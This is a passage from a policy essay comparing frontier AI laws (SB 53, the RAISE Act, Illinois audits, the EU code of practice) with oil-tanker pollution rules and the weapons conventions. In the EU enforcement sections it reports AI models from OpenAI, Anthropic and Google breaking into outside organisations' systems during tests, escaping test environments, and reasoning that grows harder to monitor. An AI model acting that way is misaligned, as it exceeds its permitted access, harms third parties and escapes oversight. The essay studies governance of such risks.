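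A less obvious response is to keep separate voluntary and binding documents. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic keeps its compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can then put ambitious promises in the voluntary document, where it hopes breaking them carries no penalty, and safer wording in the binding one. Leaving the hardest promises to keep out of the binding document weakens the law even if that document becomes no vaguer.

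California's SB 53 may limit the protection a company gets from putting its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy separate from its frontier AI framework. The law defines a framework by its contents, namely documented protocols to assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risks, and not by its title. The attorney general could therefore argue that a detailed voluntary policy also fits the definition, so the company must follow both documents. If a court agreed, companies would have a reason to make their voluntary policies vaguer too.

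A fair test would compare the same company's documents before and after the law took effect, and could score them on the criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied to voluntary frameworks. A lower score for the compliance documents would support the worry, especially if the losses were concentrated in numerical thresholds and promises to pause. Without that comparison, the fact that two companies have separate documents is only suggestive.

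Regulators could also limit vagueness by saying how much detail is enough. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen others (2026), treats this as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. The report describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions while government bodies verify their claims. It says the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Two of the report's writers have since joined opposite sides of this bargain, one at the Office of Emergency Services and the other at Anthropic.

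*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the flexible approach. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument is strong for the choice of tests, which can become obsolete within months. It is weaker for questions that don't depend on the state of the technology, such as whether a company must publish a rating for every category it has named or announce a rule before relying on it.

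### New York, and the Illinois audits

New York's law follows the same general model but has a shorter reporting deadline. The RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced a maximum fine of $3 million for later violations and a new office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers and report on them annually. The office could provide some of the regular scrutiny that California lacks. The shorter deadline will help only with incidents that meet the legal definition.

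Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but legislators later removed the requirement.

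| Law | In force | Score | Regular outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | high, medium, high | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | high, medium, high | Assessments by a state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | high, medium, high | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

All three laws score high on obligation because a company cannot opt out of them, and high on delegation because a court can rule on a disputed breach. They score medium on precision because each company still defines its own thresholds and safeguards. The laws differ mainly in how anyone would discover a breach, which the scores do not reflect. In California, a non-profit raised both complaints about frameworks after reading public documents, and OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

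An auditor checking OpenAI against its own framework would probably have dealt with the Astra complaint quickly by asking for the missing ratings. The February complaint would have been harder because the auditor would have had to choose between two readings of one sentence. A good auditor might refuse to certify compliance with a rule that vague, which would give companies a reason to write clearer rules, but a less independent auditor might accept the client's reading.

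Annual audits are also slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about seven months. An auditor at the end of the year could have documented all the missing ratings, but only after the public had been using the models for months.

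## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice, a regulator can expect to have a safety report on each of the most capable models by the day of its release, whereas auditors in Illinois will check developers once a year. The code gives companies one way to show that they obey a binding law, the AI Act of 2024.

### A binding law and a voluntary code

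The AI Act requires every "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a company that develops such a model and makes it available in the EU, to document its models and have a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a broader idea than catastrophic risk, which the Act links to the most advanced capabilities and to large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold.

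Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this.

The code details how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission (the EU's executive) and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

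The Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes a signature as creating a presumption of compliance, but the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

### What a signatory must write, test and report

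The safety chapter contains ten commitments in 40 pages. The table lists the main tasks. Most of the documents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

| Task | What the signatory must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Set measurable risk tiers, describe the safeguards for each, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier | At least two weeks before release, with an unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days of approval |
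| Risk assessment | Cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation | Before release, and again if the case for safety weakens |
| Model Report | Justify the decision to proceed, with all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each test | By release, then at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
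| Incident reports | Explain what happened, who suffered harm and what the company is doing about it | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Framework review | Check whether the framework is adequate and whether the company followed it | At least every 12 months |

The incident deadlines are among the most exact rules in the code. After a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due "not later than five days after the Signatories become aware" of their model's involvement. A company that learns of its model's involvement on 6 July and reports it on 13 July is late, unless it can show exceptional circumstances. The rule applies to cyberattacks by a model even if nobody dies or is injured, so it could cover an event like the Hugging Face breach, which California officials found too minor to fall under their state's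 law.

The code is much less precise about how much risk is acceptable. Signatories must describe and justify how "they will determine whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". In the earlier example of a biological-weapons trial, one company could set its limit at a gap of 10 points and another at 30, and both limits would be measurable. The AI Office could challenge either company's reasons, but the code sets no numerical limit for comparison.

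Signatories also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. Anthropic, which signed the code, dropped a broadly similar promise from its own policy in February 2026 because rivals might not follow. The code has no general exception for competitive pressure, though a company could try to build one into its definition of acceptable risk. The code does exempt a model from the security rules if the public can already download a more capable one.

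A company must have outside evaluators test each model unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. A public call for applicants that stays open for 20 business days can count as a sufficient search. Evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company, though the company chooses them.

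After release, the company must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This puts evaluators in a better position than METR was in October 2026, when Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review.

### Who signed, and what refusing changes

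The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that xAI would sign only the safety chapter, so the company has to show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

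Meta still has every duty in the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance "through other means". That probably means more work, because the company has to show for itself that its methods are good enough. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

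But refusing to sign the code also gives a provider more room to argue about reporting deadlines. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and only the code sets specific deadlines, of two, five, 10 or 15 days depending on the type of incident. A non-signatory that reported a cyberattack after nine days could argue that nine days was reasonable.

### What the Act adds to the score

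| Version | Score | Consequence of breaking a promise |
|---|---|---|
| The code's text, with no AI Act behind it | low, medium, medium | Criticism, including from outside evaluators |
| A signature on the code | medium, medium, medium | Loss of an easier way to show compliance |
| The code and the Act together | high, medium, high | An order to change, a fine or removal from the market |

On its own, the code scores medium on obligation because companies may decline to sign, but signing brings legal benefits. It scores medium on delegation because outside evaluators can publish their findings. Both scores rise to high when the code is combined with the AI Act, because no provider can opt out of the law and the Commission can rule on a breach, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice. Legal backing does not improve precision, because "acceptable" risk is just as vague in a binding rule.

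The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves took effect. It can demand documents and information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, or order its recall. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

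The EU has postponed other parts of the Act but not these powers. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products until August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Frontier developers replace their models so often that this extension should matter little to them.

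### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties. His firm represents providers, and he describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients, with one set of questions on safety and another on copyright. The Office also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblower reports and complaints from companies that build on other firms' models.

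On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October the Office was focusing on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they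 can't break out of.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 6 December, the Commission appears to have imposed no fine, ordered no corrective measure and announced no evaluation of a model under its new powers.

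### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

A formal case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as the main legal question, and lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on what happened inside a test. The same question applies to Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

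The Commission has three possible replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although a test meant to stay inside a closed environment does not obviously become a real-world test when the model escapes. Finally, the Commission could argue that a company that later sold the same model, or a closely related one, should have included the escape in its risk assessment, in which case the breach would be the release and the exemption would not matter.

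The code is clearer than the Act here. Its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Its security measures include isolating models so that they can't copy themselves out. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, and the code cannot extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, a promise about testing is backed only by the code, and the high scores for obligation and delegation don't apply to the period in which the worst known incidents occurred.

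### Changes that may be due to the code

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is the best evidence that the code has changed a company's policy. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, but its May 2026 compliance document includes harmful manipulation. This is probably because the code, unlike California's law, requires companies to assess that risk.

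Two other cases are weaker evidence. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code appeared, but the company had already been researching manipulation for years. xAI published its overdue final framework 20 days after saying it would sign the safety chapter, but it may simply have finished late.

All three are changes to documents, which may not match what the companies do. The public can't tell whether OpenAI privately assigned the risk tiers missing from its GPT-6 Astra documentation, but the AI Office should be able to, because the code entitles it to an unredacted Model Report and to further records on request. The public gets only summaries, and only when publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code may therefore have changed conduct in ways that only the AI Office can see.

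A better test would need a record of what companies did before the code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the code's third draft with the commitments and practices that leading companies had already adopted. Repeating that comparison now would show where companies have changed their commitments or practices, though some would have done so without the code.

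### Who decides what counts as safe

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what to disclose and how to describe it, and they present value judgments as technical findings. In one of her examples, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request during testing, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, treating the model as capable but unwilling. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it, but another company could score refusals as failures and report a safer-looking model.

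In a second example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment. Even with better science, companies would still have to choose how much loss of monitoring to accept. Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points where companies make such choices and require them to explain their decision at each one. She does not want the Office to dictate those decisions, because she thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong goal for a technology that changes this fast.

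In the code, Samwald and colleagues describe the best methods for ensuring safety as "an evolving challenge" and let companies use alternatives that achieve equal or better results. Many of the rules refer to the "state of the art" instead of a specific test, so the standard should rise as research improves.

This defence works better than it first appears because the glossary distinguishes "best practice" from "state of the art". "Best practice" means whatever the leading providers accept as best, which would let a lax industry set its own standard. "State of the art" goes beyond this to the forefront of research, governance and technology. The Office could therefore find that every company had fallen behind, much as the court in the tugboat case found a whole industry's custom inadequate.

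As with California's law, the defence is weaker for questions that don't depend on the state of the technology, such as how much danger the public should bear. The EU could set a maximum probability of mass death, or at least require every provider to state its own figure, without locking in any test method. The code instead allows purely qualitative estimates such as "moderate" or "critical", which makes companies' limits hard to compare.

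### Staff and access

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one person for each of the more than 30 providers to question. METR needed 11 weeks to examine one question at one company. The Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and it now has a lead scientific adviser, but it will still have to choose a few cases and leave most claims unchecked.

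Three advocacy groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify declarations about, for example, how much computing power a company used and how its models scored on tests.

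The Office also relies on companies to tell it about incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to reporting linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post. To tell whether OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline, outsiders would need to know when it learned that its models were involved and when it notified the EU.

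The Office's main advantage over other evaluators is its legal power to demand access to models. Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and the institute could not compel it to. The Office can fine a company that refuses access, though the testing exemption may limit this power for unreleased models. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the frontier labs. These teams could see a failed test as it happened rather than read about it later, but the Office would need many more than 36 people to staff them.

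## Oil tankers: discharge limits and equipment rules

Governments that tried to stop tankers from dumping oil at sea also had too few inspectors. They limited how much oil crews could discharge and required owners to install particular equipment. Both sets of rules were binding and precise and covered the same ships, but crews often broke the discharge limits, while nearly every owner installed the equipment. In *Regime Design Matters*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1994) set out to explain the difference.

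### The two sets of rules

After a tanker delivers its cargo, some oil clings to the tank walls. Crews used to fill some empty tanks with seawater as ballast, to steady the ship, and wash out the others with seawater. The cheapest way to get rid of the oily water was to pump it overboard. By the 1970s this practice put about a million tons of oil into the sea each year. That was roughly twice as much as accidents did, but only about a quarter of oil pollution from all sources (Mitchell 1995, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*).

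A 1954 treaty limited discharges near coasts to 100 parts of oil per million parts of water. In 1969, governments agreed on three new limits, which took effect in 1978 and are now part of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The flag state in the table is the country where the ship is registered.

| Discharge limit | Where it applies | Who could detect a breach | Whose courts could act |
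|---|---|---|---|
| No visible trace of oil | Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas | Air and naval patrols | The country that detected it |
| 60 litres of oil per mile | Everywhere else | Air and naval patrols | The flag state |
| 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity | The whole voyage back to load more oil | Inspectors in the loading port | The country that detected it or the flag state |

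The third limit is the strictest. A tanker that can carry 150,000 tons may discharge up to ten tons on the voyage back. It would discharge about 600 tons if the crew took no precautions. Crews could meet this limit without new equipment by collecting the oily water in one tank, draining the water from beneath the oil and loading the next cargo on top of what remained. The oil industry supported the discharge limits partly because it wanted to avoid equipment rules.

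MARPOL added equipment rules in 1973 and 1978 that covered segregated ballast tanks and crude oil washing. Segregated ballast tanks keep ballast water away from the cargo. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with sprayed oil instead of seawater, so most of the residue is delivered with the cargo. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

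### How many tankers complied

| Rule | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Equipment, large tankers built before 1980 | 94% had at least one of the two technologies |
| Equipment, large tankers built 1980–82 | 98% had segregated tanks |
| Equipment, large tankers built after 1982 | 98% had both |
| Total discharge limit, oil companies' own tankers | Average discharges about three times the limit |
| Total discharge limit, independent tankers | Average discharges about 30 times the limit |

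The equipment figures come from a register of the fleet at the end of 1991. The discharge figures come from oil company surveys that stopped in 1977, a year before the limit took legal effect, so they show how far crews had to improve but not how many later broke the law. Evidence from after 1978 is less direct. The US National Academy of Sciences assumed in its studies that half the world's tankers were exceeding the total limit in 1981 and 15–20% in 1989. Independent owners admitted that violations were common, and researchers kept finding slicks and oiled seabirds.

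If the Academy's assumptions were roughly right, discharges fell considerably in the 1980s. The new equipment may be part of the reason, since it left crews with less oily water to dump. The register shows only what owners installed, not whether crews used it. This matters for tank-washing machines, which a crew can leave switched off, but less for segregated tanks, because the ship's design keeps oil and ballast apart.

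### Who could see a breach

A tanker that makes ten trips a year for 30 years could break the total discharge limit on any of 300 trips, but its owner can break the equipment rules only once, when ordering or refitting the ship.

Captains had to record discharges in a book that port officials could read, so enforcement relied on captains to incriminate themselves. Patrols could find a slick but often couldn't tell which ship had left it. Even when they could identify the ship, they had no easy way to show that the discharge had exceeded 100 parts per million or 60 litres per mile.

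The 1969 ban on visible traces of oil was an attempt to fix this. Although it contains no number, an observer in an aircraft can apply it much more easily than a limit of 100 parts per million. It helped less than its supporters hoped, because tankers often escaped conviction even when prosecutors had aerial photographs.

The total limit was so low that an inspector could assume any tanker arriving to load with completely clean tanks had broken it. But these inspections had to take place in oil-exporting countries, most of which cared little about marine pollution. A port that inspected tankers also risked losing business to a neighbour that didn't. An oil industry official told Mitchell there was no record of any prosecution under this limit.

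An owner who wanted a tanker without the required equipment needed help from at least a shipbuilder, an insurer and a classification society. All three would know about the missing equipment before the ship sailed. Classification societies are private bodies that survey ships and certify that they meet technical standards, and insurers rely on their findings to set rates. The flag state, or a classification society acting for it, also had to survey the tanker before issuing a pollution certificate, which officials in other countries' ports could check.

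Shipowners choose and pay their classification societies, so the societies have a motive to be lenient. But a society that certified bad ships risked its reputation with insurers, and port officials could expose its mistakes. Certificates seem to have become more reliable under this scrutiny. The share of certificates listed as missing or inaccurate in reports to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, fell from 9% to 1% between 1984 and 1990.

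### Who could act, and what a breach cost

The *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, 1973*, the original MARPOL text, gave port officials much less power over discharges than over equipment. If they found evidence of an illegal discharge on the high seas, they had to send it to the flag state, which decided whether it was strong enough to prosecute. Many flag states had little reason to prosecute, because strict states would lose ship registrations and their fees to more lenient ones. A coastal state could prosecute discharges in its own waters.

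If a ship has no valid certificate, or its equipment clearly doesn't match the certificate, the port state must ensure that it "shall not sail" until it no longer poses an unreasonable threat to the sea. The port state can detain the ship without a trial or the flag state's consent. Ships from countries outside the treaty get "no more favourable treatment", so an owner can't avoid port checks by registering a ship there. Owners can claim compensation under the treaty if a port unduly delays their ship.

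These checks took little extra effort. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships entering their ports each year for breaches of several treaties. All 14 checked the pollution certificate during these inspections, even though some of their governments had voted against segregated tanks.

Penalties were also much larger for violating the equipment rules than for violating the discharge limits. From 1983 to 1990, fewer than 15% of the discharge cases that other countries referred to flag states ended in a fine, and the average fine never exceeded $7,000. The expected fine was therefore at most about $1,050 per referred case (15% of $7,000), and most discharges probably never led to a referral. Under the equipment rules, detention cost an owner several thousand dollars a day, and a forced refit could cost millions.

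Insurers and classification societies could impose a heavier penalty by keeping a tanker out of business. John Foxwell of Shell's shipping company told Mitchell that tankers "cannot get insurance without certification, and can't get certification without compliance."

Few countries ever detained a tanker over its equipment. Mitchell argues that the equipment rules worked mainly by making violations difficult. If owners had complied mainly out of fear of punishment, some would probably have sailed without the equipment at first to find out which countries would enforce the rules. Instead, owners ordered compliant ships from the start. They could also see that their competitors were paying for the same equipment, whereas a captain who kept to the discharge limits had to assume that others did not. Anthropic had a similar worry about its rivals when it dropped its general promise to hold back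 unsafe models.

### Oil prices and American power

High compliance would be weak evidence that the equipment rules worked if tanker owners had wanted the equipment anyway. Oil became much more valuable after 1973, which gave cargo owners a reason to waste less of it.

Mitchell accepts that higher oil prices explain the fall in discharges during the 1970s. Oil companies cut their discharges soon after prices rose, years before the discharge limit took effect. Independent carriers, which earned the same fee however much oil they delivered, cut theirs far less.

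Prices also explain part of the spread of crude oil washing, which saved a tanker operator about $9,000 a voyage. Owners installed it on 95% of the large tankers built from 1980 to 1982, although the rules required only segregated tanks on those ships. But if money had been the only motive, owners should have preferred the cheaper method of loading new cargo on top of old residue, and independents should have lagged behind oil companies again. Neither happened, so Mitchell credits both prices and the treaty.

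Segregated tanks are the clearest evidence that the treaty changed behaviour. They added several million dollars to the price of a new tanker, reduced the cargo it could carry and brought the owner no economic benefit. Owners installed them widely only when the rules required it.

The other rival explanation is American power. The United States had threatened to impose equipment rules on its own if other countries refused. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) describes the United States as a far more powerful advocate than Britain, which had led earlier efforts. But the United States accounted for less than 5% of new tankers built, 7% of registrations and 20% of oil imports. Owners could have satisfied an American rule by equipping just enough tankers to serve American ports. Japan had a larger share of all three markets and had opposed segregated tanks.

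This argument convincingly explains why owners around the world complied, but American pressure still accounts for much of why the rule existed. Enforcement also depended on rich importing countries whose ports owners needed to use. A similar rule backed only by countries with small markets might have failed.

### Later evidence

Satellites have since made slicks much easier to find without making it much easier to punish polluters. The European Maritime Safety Agency has run a satellite monitoring service since 2007, according to Lloyd's List's *EU countries not using the tools available to fight pollution*. The service identified 7,731 possible spills in EU seas in 2022 and 2023. *EU Auditors find the Union is not doing enough to prevent pollution* reported that governments followed up less than half of the alerts and confirmed pollution in just 7% of cases. One reason was the delay between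 the satellite image and the check. Prosecutions were rare, and penalties were low.

These alerts cover all kinds of ships, and some may have been false alarms, so the figures don't show how often tankers break the limits today. They do suggest that the problems of the 1980s persist despite much better detection.

The European Court of Auditors' *EU actions tackling sea pollution by ships* (2025) found that member states often missed their mandatory targets for inspecting ships in port. It also describes how owners still change flags to avoid rules. Ships under EU flags must go to approved yards for recycling, but an owner can switch to another flag first. In 2022, EU flags covered 14.2% of the world fleet but only 6.1% of ships at the end of their lives. Part of that gap could be because EU-flagged ships are newer.

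Crews can also defeat some kinds of equipment. MARPOL rules reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, a US agency, require a filter for certain discharges, with a device that automatically stops the flow if the oil content exceeds 15 parts per million. This builds the discharge limit into the equipment. Some crews have bypassed the filter with a "magic pipe", a removable hose that carries waste over the side. They hide the hose before an inspection and falsify the record book.

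Insurers can keep a tanker out of business only if its owner needs their cover. Since early 2022, Russia has built up a "shadow fleet" of old, poorly insured tankers to get around a Western cap on the price of its oil. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2024) estimated that building up the fleet cost $10 billion and found that these ships were carrying close to 70% of Russia's seaborne oil exports. Most of the ships probably still have the segregated tanks they were built with, but mainstream insurers now have little influence over how owners maintain or operate them.

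### A precise rule and a checkable rule

The scores below rate the duties of tanker owners and crews.

| Rule | Score | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge limits on the high seas | high, high, medium | Fewer than 15% of referred cases ended in a fine |
| Discharge limits in a country's own waters | high, high, high | Authorities dropped 36% of cases for lack of evidence |
| Equipment rules | high, high, high | At least 94% of large tankers complied |

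Delegation on the high seas seems medium, though a high rating could be argued there too because a flag state's courts can impose fines. The countries that wanted to act could only inspect and report, while flag states had a financial interest in keeping shipowners happy.

The last two rows have the same score but very different results. A limit of 60 litres per mile is precise, because anyone with the facts could say whether a crew had complied. But outsiders can check compliance only if they can get those facts. For the discharge limits they usually couldn't, so even a court with full authority had little to rule on.

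Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could have enforced the total discharge limit by looking into tanks, but their governments did not want it enforced. Mitchell concludes that enforcers need a motive to act, the practical ability and the legal authority. The equipment rules gave enforcement work to people who already had the motive.

Rules requiring visible equipment, which others checked before the ship sailed, worked better than rules limiting discharges that nobody saw. The comparison can't show how much visibility alone contributed, because the equipment rules also had stronger penalties and fewer occasions for a breach, and they benefited from an industry with few shipyards and an established system of surveys and insurance. Mitchell doubts that the approach would suit problems such as protecting wildlife, where there is rarely any equipment to require.

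### The price of checkability

The equipment rules were an expensive way to keep oil out of the sea. In his 1995 teaching case, Mitchell estimates that segregated tanks cost $5 million per tanker and $1,500 per voyage, whereas careful operation could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The discharge limits would have given the same protection for much less money if crews had obeyed them. Mitchell accepts that the equipment may have cost more than the cleaner sea was worth.

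Equipment rules can also lock in a technology. An owner who finds a cheaper way to run a ship just as cleanly must still buy the required tanks. These rules are slow to change. Under the treaty's usual procedure, a proposed amendment to the technical rules must circulate for at least six months before governments consider it, and governments then have at least ten months to object.

The threat of these rules encouraged invention before they became final. Oil companies developed a way to load new oil on top of old residue after governments tightened the discharge limits in 1962, and they perfected crude oil washing after the 1973 conference. In 1978, negotiators accepted crude oil washing as an alternative to segregated tanks on older ships, but not on new ones. This spared many owners of older ships a costly refit.

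## The biological and chemical weapons conventions

Biological and chemical weapons are easy to hide. A government can, for example, hide a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine factory. The two treaties that ban these weapons deal with this problem very differently. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects factories and watches governments destroy their stocks.

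### What each treaty bans

Each party to the biological convention promises "never in any circumstance to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" microbes or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (text reproduced by NTI, a US non-profit). Prophylactic purposes include making vaccines. The treaty also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Its second article gave parties nine months to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful uses (copy from Kenya's interior ministry, 2024).

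The Biological Weapons Convention's ban on biological agents depends on their purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and much of the work looks the same in both cases. The purpose must justify both the type and the quantity of an agent, but the treaty does not set a numerical limit on quantity.

The chemical convention, in the version published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), forbids parties "to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons". It also bans using them, preparing to use them and helping anyone else do any of these things. Its definition of a chemical weapon also depends on purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, in a suitable type and quantity. The treaty's lists of chemicals determine what governments must declare and where inspectors routinely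 go. An unlisted new nerve agent is therefore still banned as a weapon, but inspectors are less likely to come across it.

| Convention | Score | Who can check | Who can respond to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, 1972 | high, medium, low | Other governments, with their own intelligence | The UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto |
| Chemical, 1993 | high, high, medium | OPCW inspectors | The member governments, which can suspend a member's rights, and the Security Council |

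Both treaties score high on obligation, like the 1963 test ban, although a party can withdraw from either on about three months' notice. The chemical convention's medium score for delegation is debatable, since its inspectors have a legal right of entry. But they can't penalise anyone, and the governments that vote on consequences are themselves parties to the treaty. The biological convention relies on its parties to monitor one another, much as the Council of Europe's AI convention does.

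### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped write the biological convention and, with the United States and Britain, became one of its three official custodians. It then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons in secret while making vaccines and medicines. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and built a factory in Kazakhstan that could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

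In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and repeated that explanation when the United States raised the outbreak in 1980 under the Biological Weapons Convention's consultation clause. Some American scientists found it plausible for years because no outsiders could investigate at the scene.

Insiders exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. The American and British governments privately pressed the Soviet leadership, and their experts visited several sites in 1991. In May 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues finally reached the city the following month, interviewed victims'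 families and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States that autumn and gave a fuller account of the programme.

The treaty's procedures played almost no part in this. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations, but the accused party can lie. It can also complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation. A complaint has to include evidence, and the best evidence came from spies and defectors whom Western governments wanted to protect. No government lodged a formal complaint about the Soviet programme.

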